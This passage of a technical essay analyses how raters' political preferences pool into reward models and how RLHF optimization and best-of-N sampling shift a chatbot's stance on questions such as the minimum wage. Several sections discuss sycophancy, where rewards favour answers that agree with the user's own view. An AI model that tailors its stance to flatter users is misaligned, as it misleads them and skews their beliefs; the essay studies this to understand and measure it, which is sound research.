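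But this doesn't test the suggestion. A respondent at 3 on a scale from 0 to 10 rated policies at 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10, which all lie toward the other side, and both rules predict that ratings fall in that direction. The survey measured how people with moral convictions react to compromise, so it leaves open how they react to a stronger version of what they already believe.

### Attraction to people more extreme than oneself

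Psychologists have found that people also tend to favor the extreme when choosing whose company to keep. In *Homophily and acrophily as drivers of political segregation*, Goldenberg, Abruzzo and colleagues (2023) use "acrophily" for the tendency to prefer people whose political views are more extreme than one's own. It can exist alongside homophily, the preference for people who are similar to oneself.

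The four studies had 1,235 participants. In the first three, people looked at pictures of police brutality against Black demonstrators and rated their own negative emotions. They then saw six other people's reactions to the same picture and removed three of those people from later rounds. Compared with choosing by similarity alone, liberals tended to keep more outraged people and conservatives less outraged ones. Both groups still cared about similarity, so their choices fell between choosing only by similarity and choosing only by level of outrage.

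The task in the fourth study is closer to rating a stance. Participants rated their support for four policies, on subjects such as gun control and the military budget, from 1 to 7. They then saw seven people, one at each point of the scale, and chose one to keep. On average they chose someone only 0.12 points more extreme than themselves. The effect doubled when Goldenberg and colleagues left out participants already at the end of the scale, who had nobody more extreme to choose.

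A shift of 0.12 points equals about 0.04 on the scale from −1 to 1 used for the minimum-wage answers. A rater at 0.5 would then like an answer at 0.54 best, so the reward would still have a single peak, almost at the rater's own position. But 0.12 is an average, and it would be the same if 94% of people chose someone at exactly their own position and 6% chose someone two points further out.

Zimmerman, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Attraction to politically extreme users on social media*, looked for acrophily outside the laboratory, using a survey experiment with 388 people and an analysis of 3.9 million retweet ties on Twitter. They found it there too. It was stronger among conservatives on Twitter and was associated with more hostility toward the other side.

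Acrophily may not extend to raters. People choose company partly to belong to a group, and someone comparing two chatbot answers isn't joining one. When Goldenberg and colleagues asked participants which reactions were most typical of their own political camp, they picked ones more extreme than their own, and those who did so most also showed the most acrophily. A retweet is also a public act that shows followers where one stands and spreads the message, whereas a rating is normally private and the form asks which answer is better. Goldenberg and colleagues caution that choosing ties may differ from choosing representatives, and rating a text is even less like choosing ties. Raters might still be influenced by their sense of what is typical of their camp. A progressive rater, for example, may give a forceful answer extra credit because it sounds like what progressives say.

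### Ratings of chatbot answers

*Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025) is the largest study of how people judge the politics of chatbot answers. It collected about 180,000 paired judgments from 10,007 Americans on answers to 30 political questions. Respondents, including Democrats, saw most leading models as slanted to the left. When the researchers prompted the models to be neutral, respondents rated the answers as less slanted and of higher quality.

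That is evidence against the idea that raters simply reward strong stances, but it is weaker evidence about the rule each person follows. Suppose a model's usual answer on the minimum wage is at 0.4 and its neutral answer is at 0. Under either rule, opponents of a raise prefer the neutral answer and supporters beyond 0.2 prefer the usual one. The rules predict different preferences only for mild supporters, between 0 and 0.2, and an average over all respondents reveals little about that group. If firm supporters also rated the neutral answer higher, neither rule would explain it, and it would be more likely that people want balance from a chatbot whatever their own opinion. A neutrality prompt can also change an answer's wording and the number of arguments it covers, as well as its conclusion.

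*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants and four political topics. People preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged them, and considered the agreeing chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased. The two studies are consistent if raters penalize slant when they notice it, but notice it mostly when it goes against their own views. In that case, telling raters to penalize bias would do little to stop them from rewarding one-sided answers they agree with.

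Brief conversations with the agreeing chatbots also made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Rathje and colleagues traced this effect to the one-sided selection of facts, while people's enjoyment came from validation. If raters also enjoy validation, a warm answer at 0.5 might please a mild supporter as much as a fierce answer at 1. The reward would then favor the rater's side without favoring stronger stances.

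An answer that agrees and an answer that disagrees usually fall on opposite sides of the neutral point, so both rules predict the same preference for most raters. To tell the rules apart, an experimenter would have to show a mild supporter of a raise two answers that both support it, one mild and one strong, with the same facts, length and tone. Neither of these studies did this, and no published study of chatbot ratings seems to have done it. The experiments on voters make it more likely that most people's ratings peak near their own position, but those experiments all concern candidates or peers rather than chatbot answers.

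### How steady a rating is

Even the right experiment would have to account for inconsistent raters, since research in 2026 found that repeated ratings by the same annotator can differ widely. If the differences are random, they flatten the slope. Suppose a rater would choose the stronger of two answers 70% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.85 in Bradley-Terry scores. If 15.5% of the choices are reversed, the stronger answer still wins more often, but only 64% of the time, and the gap shrinks by a third, to 0.57.

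Random errors also make a rare rule look more common than it is, because they pull every share toward one half. In the health care experiment, 14.7% of voters were directional, but because of these errors, 25.7% of choices were directional. A few ratings can't show which rule a single rater follows, because it takes about a hundred comparisons to tell someone who picks the stronger answer 60% of the time from someone who picks at random.

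More ratings help less if the changes aren't random. Jenke's respondents chose differently depending on the scale they saw, and a rater who thinks about policy at one time and conviction at another has no single slope to estimate. Experimenters can at least measure mistakes by including pairs on which every rule agrees, as Tomz and Van Houweling did. For example, under every rule, a rater at 0.5 should prefer an answer at 0.5 to one at −1.

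## How many raters' judgments turn into one reward curve

A reward model gives each answer one score, however many people did the rating. When raters disagree about the minimum wage, fitting the model merges their views into a single curve over the stance scale. Whether that curve has a peak depends mainly on the rule the raters follow, but also on which answers they compare.

### Averaging utilities

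The simplest way to pool raters is to average their utilities. For directional raters at positions v₁, v₂ and so on, with mean position v̄, this gives

average of (vᵢ × s) = v̄ × s,

a straight line whose slope is the mean position. For raters who judge by squared distance, multiplying out the square and averaging gives

average of −(vᵢ − s)² = −(s − v̄)² − V,

where V is the variance of the raters' positions. V is the same for every answer, so the curve peaks at v̄.

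Take three raters at −0.6, 0.2 and 0.7. Their mean is 0.1 and their variance is about 0.29.

| Stance (s) | Directional average | Proximity average |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.10 | −1.50 |
| −0.5 | −0.05 | −0.65 |
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0.10 | −1.10 |

If these raters judge by distance, the pooled reward peaks near neutral and the balanced answer scores best of the five. If they judge by direction, the reward rises all the way to strong support, but only gently, because the opponent cancels most of what the two supporters contribute. When the directional averages are used as Bradley-Terry scores, the predicted share of choices favoring strong support over strong opposition is 55%.

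Neither curve shows how much the raters disagree. Three raters all at 0.1 would produce the same line, and a proximity curve with the same shape but 0.29 higher.

Real groups of raters probably contain both kinds. Suppose a share d are directional, with utility 2vs to match the scale of the others, who judge by squared distance. The average utility is then 2v̄s − (1 − d)s² plus a constant, which peaks at v̄/(1 − d). With 15% directional raters, roughly the share Tomz and Van Houweling estimated for voters, a mean of 0.1 gives a peak at 0.12. With the same mean, the peak reaches the end of the scale only when 90% of raters are directional. A directional minority therefore shifts the pooled peak very little, unless its members feel much more strongly than the other raters.

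### When intensity outweighs numbers

Developers can't average raters' utilities directly, because they see only which answers raters choose. A Bradley-Terry reward model is fitted to the share of raters who choose each answer, and that share follows the mean utility only when preferences are weak.

Suppose four directional raters stand at −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.9, and compare strong support (s = 1) with strong opposition (s = −1). The gap in utility for each rater is 2v. The rater at 0.9 has a gap of 1.8 and chooses strong support 86% of the time. The other three have a gap of −0.4, so they lean toward strong opposition but still choose strong support 40% of the time. The pooled chance of choosing strong support is

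(3 × 0.40 + 0.86) / 4 ≈ 0.52.

One person who feels strongly has outweighed three who feel mildly. If every utility is multiplied by 5, the rater at 0.9 chooses strong support almost every time, while the other three each choose it only 12% of the time. The pooled chance of choosing strong support falls to about 0.34, so the majority's preference wins.

The reason is the shape of the logistic function. Near a gap of zero it is almost straight, and each extra unit of utility adds about 25 percentage points to the chance of choosing an answer. A rater who feels 4.5 times as strongly then moves the pooled share about 4.5 times as far. For large gaps the function flattens out, because the chance of choosing an answer cannot exceed 100%. Each rater then counts for about one vote, however strongly they feel. In this example, multiplying the utilities by 1.5 is enough to bring the split to 50%.

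Bradley-Terry utilities measure preference relative to the randomness in a person's choices. Multiplying them by 5 can mean that raters care five times as much or that they choose more consistently. Clearer instructions or more careful raters could therefore reverse the slope of the pooled reward without changing anybody's opinion. This matters less if the same four people judge by distance. The pooled reward then peaks near their mean of 0.075 when preferences are weak and at the majority's position of −0.2 when they are strong, whereas for directional raters the best answer jumps from one end of the scale to the other.

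The reward curve also depends on which pairs raters compare. With the multiplied utilities, 51% choose the more supportive of two neighboring answers on the five-point scale, because a step of 0.5 keeps the utility gaps small enough for intensity to affect the choices. Only 34% choose strong support over strong opposition. A reward model fitted only to neighboring pairs would rise toward strong support and predict that 54% choose it over strong opposition. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can match all of these choices, even though Bradley-Terry describes each rater perfectly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that a family of models can fit every individual and still fail to fit the population.

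*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the scores can't match every choice, a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that an answer beats a randomly drawn alternative. This assumes unlimited data and a separate, unconstrained score for each answer. If all pairs of the five answers are equally common, strong opposition ranks first in the multiplied example.

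The Borda rule gives little protection against directional raters, despite its reputation for favoring compromises and marking down polarizing options. Suppose these raters choose with perfect consistency and 60% of them oppose a raise. The strongly opposed answer wins 60% of its comparisons with every other answer. The balanced answer wins 60% against supportive answers and 40% against opposing ones, so it wins half overall.

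Some developers go further and replace each pair's votes with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments have done this, treating the minority's votes as noise. With enough votes per pair, a 52% majority then produces the same data as a 95% majority, so raters' slight preference for stronger stances can become a steep rise in the reward.

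Choices alone don't determine the average utility. Four identical raters at about −0.07 would produce the same 34% as the group with multiplied utilities, although that group's mean position is positive. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) propose also using the time raters take. In their model, a rater gathers noisy impressions until one answer is far enough ahead, so strong preferences lead to quick choices. They prove that choices and times together recover the average preference, even from anonymous raters who each judge a single pair, if all raters wait for the same lead before deciding.

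They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. Its agreement with the true average was 0.998, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for the standard fit. The gain is small, though it might be larger for political questions, which may divide people more than the timing of a payment does. Standard datasets of ratings don't include response times, and for long answers raters would spend much of that time reading.

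### When distance produces two peaks

The single peak at the mean comes partly from squaring the distance. *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies* (2022), a paper on models of legislators' votes, calls both quadratic and bell-shaped utilities common in the field. They nearly match close to a person's own position. Further away, quadratic utility drops ever faster, while bell-shaped utility levels off because a rater who already dislikes an answer hardly cares if it gets worse.

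Suppose half the raters are at −0.7 and half at 0.7, with 0 as neutral. If their utility is quadratic, the average peaks at 0. If it is bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a maximum of 1, the average has two peaks, at about 0.5 near each group's position, and falls to 0.07 at neutral. If each rater's utility falls in proportion to an answer's distance from their position, the average is flat from −0.7 to 0.7.

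Raters who choose consistently can create the same valley even when their utility is quadratic. If these two groups always choose the nearer answer and see all pairs of the five answers equally often, mild support and mild opposition each win 62.5% of their comparisons, the balanced answer wins 50%, and the strong answers each win 37.5%. A Bradley-Terry reward would rank the answers in that order. If the raters are noisier, so that their quadratic utilities serve directly as Bradley-Terry scores, the balanced answer ranks first. So a valley at neutral may only mean that each group has an answer it likes better, and doesn't show that anyone dislikes balance.

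### A line or a distant peak

Suppose the raters compare only answers whose stance, s, is between −0.2 and 0.2. One reward model fits a line, 0.4 × s. Another fits a curve, −(s − 0.6)²/3, which peaks at 0.6. Both score an answer at 0.2 exactly 0.16 higher than an answer at −0.2. When raters compare an answer at 0.2 with one at 0, the line predicts that 52.0% of them choose the more supportive answer, and the curve predicts 51.7%. Separating the two predictions by two standard errors would take about 90,000 comparisons of that pair.

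Outside the range, the line and the curve imply different targets for training. Under the line, 58% of raters would choose an answer at 1 over one at 0.2, whereas under the curve the two answers are equally good, since both are 0.4 from the peak. About 160 comparisons of that pair would be enough to distinguish the line from the curve.

Curvature is hard to measure over a narrow range, although slope is easy to measure there. Surveys have the same problem when party positions take too few distinct values. When Lewis and King switched to each party's average position in their Norwegian data, they had only seven positions per issue, and the typical standard error of the penalty on strength rose from 0.03 to 0.11. The estimated penalty rose from 0.29 to 2.78 for immigration and fell from 0.32 to −0.46 on the general left-right scale, where it became a bonus for strength.

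Comparisons of chatbot answers are likely to be narrow in this way, because developers usually take the answers from a model that already hedges on political questions. If 1% of the model's answers express strong support, only about 2% of random pairs include such an answer. The shape of the fitted reward at the end of the scale then depends mostly on how the reward model extrapolates. Adding strong answers written for the comparison would help, but the wider pairs this creates also give more weight to the majority and less to how strongly each rater feels, as with the four raters above. A change in slope between narrow and wide pairs could therefore come from this shift in weight or from a real peak.

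### Inner products and ideal points

How a reward model extrapolates depends on how developers build it. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of an answer's features, which is an inner product. If stance is one of those features, it contributes its weight times s, which is linear in s. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this case with separate weights for each rater and calls it "linear social choice". Rabinowitz and Macdonald's theory has the same form when it covers several issues, and Merrill and colleagues write it as the scalar product of the voter's and candidate's positions. Averaging the raters' inner products gives another inner product with the average weights, so pooling keeps the directional form.

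Personalizing the reward doesn't change this. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) learn a set of features from many raters, then freeze them and fit only the weights for each new person, using just a few examples. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) also fits a direction for each user, the sum of a shared direction and a personal deviation. Methods like these can give supporters and opponents of a raise opposite slopes. But if stance enters as a single feature, a mild supporter, at 0.1, still gets a reward that is highest at strong support.

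A linear reward can peak at some stance if the features allow it. Apart from a constant, the proximity utility −(v − s)² equals 2v × s − 1 × s², which is the inner product of the rater's weights (2v, −1) and the answer's features (s, s²). A language model represents an answer with thousands of numbers, and some combination of them may well track s², hedging, or something else that separates strong answers from mild ones. Developers also often train those numbers together with the weights. The linear form makes a monotone reward easy to get, but an auditor would have to score actual answers to know whether a particular reward model has a peak.

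A linear reward fitted in the usual way can also rank an answer above one that every rater prefers, as Ge and colleagues prove. This can happen because the same weights are fitted to all the comparisons at once, and pairs that are common or differ greatly in their features have the most influence on the fit. On one question, all raters might prefer a measured answer to a firm one, but a weight on stance learned mostly from other comparisons could still give the firm answer the higher reward.

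*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) instead builds distance into the reward. It uses the psychologist Clyde Coombs's ideal point model, which applies the proximity rule in a space of answers where each person's position is their ideal point. In PAL's Model A, a learned function maps the prompt and answer to a point, and the score is the squared distance from that point to the user's ideal point, so lower scores are better. Each ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes that all users share, so a new user needs only a new set of weights.

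PAL's Model B lets the ideal point depend on the prompt and replaces distance with an angle. It scales the answer's vector and the user's vector to length 1, then takes their inner product. A longer answer vector therefore can't raise the score, although it can with an ordinary inner product. The model resembles Matthews's version of directional theory, in which the direction of a position counts but its intensity doesn't.

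Even Model A doesn't guarantee a peak at a moderate stance. It measures distance in a space that it learns from the comparisons. If those comparisons cover only mild answers, the model may place the ideal point far beyond them. Chen and colleagues also complain that rigid rating rubrics remove the differences between people from current datasets. On such data, a good fit from either kind of model would be weak evidence of how raters judge contested answers when they follow their own views.

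### Toward one side, or toward the user's side

So far the reward has had the same slope for every prompt. But a reward model also reads the prompt, which may show what the user thinks. Let u be 1 if the prompt favors a raise, −1 if it opposes one and 0 if it takes no side. A directional reward could then be

r = (a + b × u) × s.

Here a is the slope toward one side of the debate for all users, and b is the slope toward whichever side the prompt takes. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, the slope is 0.5 for supporters, −0.3 for opponents and 0.1 for users who reveal no view. The average over equal numbers of supporters and opponents is also 0.1, so neither that average nor an audit that uses only neutral questions would reveal b.

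Shapira and colleagues study a bias of the second kind. They call an answer agreeing if it endorses the user's false belief and correcting if it doesn't, and measure how raters judge pairs that contain one of each. Their mixed-pair bias statistic, in its Bradley-Terry form, is

B(x) = average of log[P(y₁ preferred to y₀) / P(y₀ preferred to y₁)],

where y₁ is an agreeing answer and y₀ a correcting answer to prompt x, both drawn from the base policy. Because the statistic follows the prompt's side, it can be positive for prompts on both sides of the same dispute. Collecting prompts evenly from the two sides therefore doesn't remove the bias.

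If some set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces the raters' choices exactly, B equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. In that case, light optimization moves the model toward agreement if B is positive and toward correction if B is negative, though harder optimization can reverse the direction.

B can be negative even when the agreeing side wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of mixed pairs overall, but B is about −0.09, because the fawning answer's large negative log-odds outweigh the small positive log-odds of the other nine.

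The guarantee also weakens when no set of scores fits the choices, which tends to happen when raters with different views are pooled. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers where B is 0.32 but the fitted reward favors correction by 0.07. They also prove a bound on how far B and the fitted reward can diverge. If all actual and predicted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions for those pairs are off by 2 percentage points on average, a B above 0.22 ensures that the reward favors agreement.

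B doesn't measure how strongly an answer agrees with the user, because it sorts answers into only two groups. On the minimum wage, "probably yes" and "yes, now" would both count as agreeing with a supporter. A reward that gave every answer on the user's side the same bonus would produce a positive B without any pull toward the extreme. Detecting such a pull requires comparing mild and strong answers that both agree with the user, which B doesn't do.

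Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. A rater may find agreement more supportive of the user, even without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and prefer answers that match it. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, since the rater and the user are then the same person. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this "author-coupled" rating leads to more sycophantic rewards and models than rating by independent people, but they did not test this.

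Suppose the three raters at −0.6, 0.2 and 0.7 judge by direction. If they rate answers to other people's prompts, their average slope is 0.1 whatever the prompt says, so a = 0.1 and b = 0. If they instead write prompts that reveal their own side and rate the answers, the opponent's prompts get a slope of −0.6 and the two supporters' prompts get an average slope of 0.45, so a = −0.075 and b = 0.525. The raters' views largely canceled out when pooled, but now the reward rises strongly toward whichever side the user takes, all the way to the end of the scale. If the same three people judge by distance, author-coupled rating still makes the reward depend on the user, but it peaks at −0.6 for the opponent's prompts and at 0.45 for the supporters'.

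## What optimization does to each shape of reward

How far a model moves toward high-scoring answers depends on the reward curve, the answers the model gave before training, and the optimization pressure η. For a simple base policy, the outcome is easy to calculate exactly.

### The best policy for a given reward

The training objective is the average reward minus KL(π ‖ π_base)/η. The policy that maximizes it multiplies the base probability of each answer y by an exponential of its reward:

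π*(y) = π_base(y) × e^(η r(y)) / Z.

Z is the average of e^(ηr) over the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = (1/η) × [log(π*(y)/π_base(y)) + log Z].

Now put this into the training objective for an arbitrary policy π. The terms in π_base cancel, which leaves

(1/η) × [log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)].

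The first term is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest at π = π*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives this and several related results from that one fact about KL divergence. Physicists know π* as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to Dymetman, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

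With the base policy and rising reward of the earlier minimum-wage example, the best policy at η = 1 gives the five answers probabilities of about 4%, 12%, 36%, 27% and 20%. Its average reward minus the penalty is 0.095, compared with 0.08 for the larger shift tried earlier. At η = 5, strong support makes up 74% of answers.

### A line and a peak

A continuous scale makes the effect of each shape clearer. Suppose the base policy's stances follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. This model usually hedges, with about two-thirds of its answers between −0.2 and 0.2 and fewer than 1% above 0.5.

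With the monotone reward r = s, the base density is proportional to e^(−s²/0.08), and training multiplies it by e^(ηs). Completing the square in the exponent gives

−s²/0.08 + ηs = −(s − 0.04η)²/0.08 + a constant.

This is another normal distribution with the same spread, and its mean has moved to 0.04η.

With the single-peaked reward r = −(s − 0.4)², the exponent is −12.5s² − η(s − 0.4)². The result is again normal, with

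mean = 0.8η / (25 + 2η) and variance = 1 / (25 + 2η).

| Pressure (η) | Monotone: mean | Monotone: spread | Peak at 0.4: mean | Peak at 0.4: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The monotone reward shifts the whole distribution at a constant rate as η increases. At η = 20, 93% of answers are above 0.5. Under the single-peaked reward, the mean is a weighted average of the base policy's mean, with weight 25, and the peak at 0.4, with weight 2η. As η increases, the mean approaches 0.4 but never passes it, and the answers cluster more tightly.

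The two rewards are hard to tell apart under light pressure. At η = 1 the means are 0.04 for the reward that keeps rising and 0.03 for the single-peaked one, because near neutral the single-peaked reward also rises, with a slope of 0.8. A small drift toward one side after a little training is therefore weak evidence about the shape of the reward. Doubling the pressure from 10 to 20 is much more informative, since it adds 0.4 to the first mean and 0.07 to the second.

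Whether the single-peaked reward raises or lowers the mean depends on where the model starts. If the base policy's mean is 0.7, already beyond the peak, this reward lowers it to 0.61, 0.57 and 0.52 at the three pressures. The same raters would therefore make a hedging model firmer and a strident model milder. The monotone reward raises the mean by 0.04η wherever the model starts, so this model would reach 0.9 at η = 5 and pass the end of the scale at η = 10.

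For a monotone reward with slope k, the shift is 0.04ηk. The three directional raters whose positions averaged 0.1 produce a slope of 0.1, which moves the mean by only 0.08 at η = 20. Disagreement among these raters slows the drift, but more optimization pressure can make up for it.

### The KL penalty as a restraint

It may seem odd that a reward with no maximum gives a definite answer at all. The reason is the KL penalty. For a policy with the base policy's spread and a mean of m, the KL divergence is m²/0.08, so training with r = s amounts to choosing the m that maximizes

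m − m²/(0.08η).

This has the same form as the centered-restraint voting model, except that the center is the base policy's mean instead of the neutral point. The penalty is almost zero for a small shift and grows with the square of the shift. At a shift of 0.04η, any further gain in reward is matched by the added penalty. At η = 20 the KL divergence is 8, and the penalty offsets half of the 0.8 gained in reward.

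A restraint centered on the base policy preserves whatever the base policy already does, including any lean. Its center also shifts if the developer changes the base policy. Suppose a developer trains at η = 10, takes the result as the new base policy, and trains again at η = 10. The second round multiplies the policy's probabilities by e^(10s) again, so the mean ends at 0.8, the same as after one round at η = 20. Under the single-peaked reward, the mean would stay below 0.4 after any number of such rounds.

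Developers can also leave the penalty out. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that some recent work on training models to reason advocates this. If the reward always rises with the strength of the stance, nothing in the objective would then favor a position short of the most extreme one.

The formula for the KL divergence also gives the shift in a more general unit. Measured in standard deviations of the base policy, the shift under r = s is

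√(2 × KL).

Shifts of 1, 2 and 4 standard deviations therefore require KL divergences of 0.5, 2 and 8. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that these are the largest shifts possible at those divergences. If rewards under the base policy have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no algorithm can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2 × KL).

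At equal KL divergence, the two shapes of reward move the mean by similar amounts. At η = 20, the single-peaked reward moves the mean to 0.25 with a KL divergence of 0.93, part of which comes from narrowing the spread. A monotone reward with the same KL divergence would move the mean to 0.27. But the monotone reward keeps rising as the mean moves further, so at the same η it leads to a much larger KL divergence than the single-peaked reward does.

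A monotone reward gives a finite shift at any η only if the base policy has thin tails or the reward is limited. Suppose the base policy has the same mean and standard deviation as the normal policy but a double-exponential distribution, in which both very mild and very strong answers are more common. Under r = s, its mean reaches 0.4 at η = 5, twice the shift of the normal policy. Above η ≈ 7.1, Z is infinite and there is no best policy. Dymetman points out that Z is always finite when the reward is bounded above, which covers every single-peaked reward and any scale with an end. In practice, a model that usually gives mild answers but occasionally gives a very strong one can move much further than its usual answers suggest.

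### Selecting the best of N answers

If reward rises with stance, best-of-N returns the answer with the highest stance, so the average shift is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) gives the exact integral for this maximum. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a short formula that is a close approximation: (0.2069 × ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴.

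| N | Shift in standard deviations | Mean stance | KL divergence | Ceiling at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.35 | 1.84 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.47 | 3.17 | 2.52 |

Best-of-N sampling achieves more than 90% of the largest shift possible for its KL divergence, but the shift grows only about as fast as √(2 ln N). Training at η = 20 reaches a mean of 0.8. Best-of-N would need about 18,000 samples per question to reach the same mean, according to Balakrishnan and colleagues' formula.

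The KL column uses the standard formula, log N − (N − 1)/N. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this can be far too high when there are few possible answers. Mroueh proves that it is an upper bound under broader conditions and exact when rewards vary continuously. With the five minimum-wage answers, selection can at most return strong support every time. The base policy gives that answer 10% of the time, so the KL divergence in that case is −log 0.1, or 2.3, by a rule in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* for policies that only filter the base policy's answers. The standard formula exceeds 2.3 from N = 27 onward and keeps growing.

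*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) explains that best-of-N and KL-penalized training both reweight the base policy toward high-reward answers. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, the two methods produce nearly the same policy as optimization pressure and answer length grow together. The two also give similar results in experiments. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) replaced best-of-N with exponential reweighting and found the same relation between the number of comparisons used to learn a reward and the improvement that reward brings.

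Unlike training, best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers, so multiplying every reward by 100 changes nothing. If stance were all that affected the reward, a slope of 0.01 would give the same shifts as a slope of 1. Best-of-N also approaches a peak quickly as N grows. With the reward that peaks at 0.4, half of the selected answers are within 0.20 of the peak at N = 4, within 0.07 at N = 16 and within 0.02 at N = 64. Training at η = 20 leaves the mean 0.15 short of the peak.

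Real rewards also depend on clarity, length and other features, which weakens best-of-n selection on stance. If stance accounts for 10% of the variance in reward and is independent of the other features, its correlation with the reward is about 0.32, and best-of-16 moves the mean stance by 0.11 instead of 0.35. KL-penalized training still shifts the mean stance by 0.04ηk, because independent features don't affect that shift.

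### When the scale has an end

On a scale that stops at 1, the monotone reward pushes the distribution toward that limit. The most common stance reaches 1 at η = 25 and stays there as η rises. At η = 20 the mean is 0.74, slightly below the 0.8 of the unbounded scale. At η = 50 it is 0.96, and 93% of answers are above 0.9. The spread also shrinks, though it stayed constant on the unbounded scale, so a policy trained this way would give less varied answers as well as more extreme ones.

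A single-peaked reward with its peak at 1 also pushes the model to the end of the scale, but more slowly, because the reward's slope flattens as the stance approaches 1. At η = 50 the mean stance is about 0.80. It might be hard to tell from the final model alone which of the two rewards was used, even though one represents raters who hold an extreme position and the other represents raters who just want more of their own side.

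### Rewards for strength on either side

Some raters may like a confident answer whichever side it takes. The simplest reward for this preference is r = |s|, the distance from neutral. Training then moves the positive half of the base distribution up and the negative half down, with peaks at 0.04η and −0.04η.

At η = 10 the peaks are at 0.4 and −0.4. The share of answers within 0.1 of neutral falls from 38% to under 5%, and the average strength rises from 0.16 to 0.41. The mean stance stays at exactly 0, but a user who asked the same question several times would get firm answers on both sides.

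With the reward r = s², the policy only spreads out around neutral while η is below 12.5, with a standard deviation of 0.26 at η = 5. At η = 12.5, every stance on the scale is equally common, and above that, the answers gather at both ends. On an unbounded scale, there would be no best policy for η ≥ 12.5.

A small lean in the base policy can upset the balance between the two camps, because equally strong answers on opposite sides earn the same reward and only the base policy determines how the answers split. If the base policy has a mean of 0.02 instead of 0, a lean too small for most audits to notice, then with r = |s| at η = 20, 69% of the answers fall in the supportive camp. The mean stance is 0.32, sixteen times the base policy's.

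Training may not preserve even that uneven split. By the derivation above, a policy π scores KL(π ‖ π*)/η below the best policy π*. If the two camps are equal, dropping one lowers the score by log 2/η. At η = 20 that is 0.035, compared with an average reward of about 0.8, so small imperfections in training could outweigh it. Dymetman makes a similar argument about tasks where every correct answer earns the same reward. In theory, a weak KL penalty keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, but when the trainable model can't match that ideal exactly, it tends to concentrate on a few of them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this tendency to the goal of maximizing average reward itself, and a KL penalty can only counteract it. If stance training works the same way, a model rewarded for confidence on either side could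 end up entirely on one side, and which side might depend on chance.

Sycophancy also produces two camps, but which one a response falls into depends on the user's view. With the earlier slopes of 0.5 for supporters of a raise, −0.3 for opponents and 0.1 for everyone else, training at η = 20 gives mean stances of 0.4, −0.24 and 0.08, so each user sees the model take a consistent stance.

### Predicting the direction of drift

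Real stances don't follow a neat distribution, and real rewards are neither lines nor parabolas. Shapira and colleagues prove a result that doesn't require either. Let g be any bounded measure of an answer, such as its stance, its strength, or whether it agrees with the user. Then

average of g under π* − average of g under π_base = Cov(g, e^(ηr)) / Z,

where the covariance is over answers from the base policy. The proof is short. The average of g under π* equals the base policy's average of g × e^(ηr), divided by Z, and subtracting the base policy's average of g leaves the covariance. So a trait becomes more common if, among the answers the model already gives, it goes together with a high exponentiated reward.

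When η is small, e^(ηr) is close to 1 + ηr, and the change is approximately

η × Cov(g, r).

When g is stance and r = s, this is η times the variance, or 0.04η as before. When r = |s|, the covariance of stance with reward is zero because the two sides cancel. If g is strength instead, the covariance is positive, so an auditor's finding depends on the measure as well as on the model.

At higher pressure, the average of g changes with η at a rate equal to the covariance of g and r under the policy trained so far. When r = s, that covariance stays at 0.04, so the average changes at a constant rate. When the reward peaks at 0.4, the covariance starts at 0.032 and drops to about 0.005 by η = 20, partly because the policy is nearer the peak and partly because its answers vary less.

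If g is a yes-or-no trait, the approximation becomes

η × p(1 − p) × (mean reward of answers with the trait − mean reward of answers without it),

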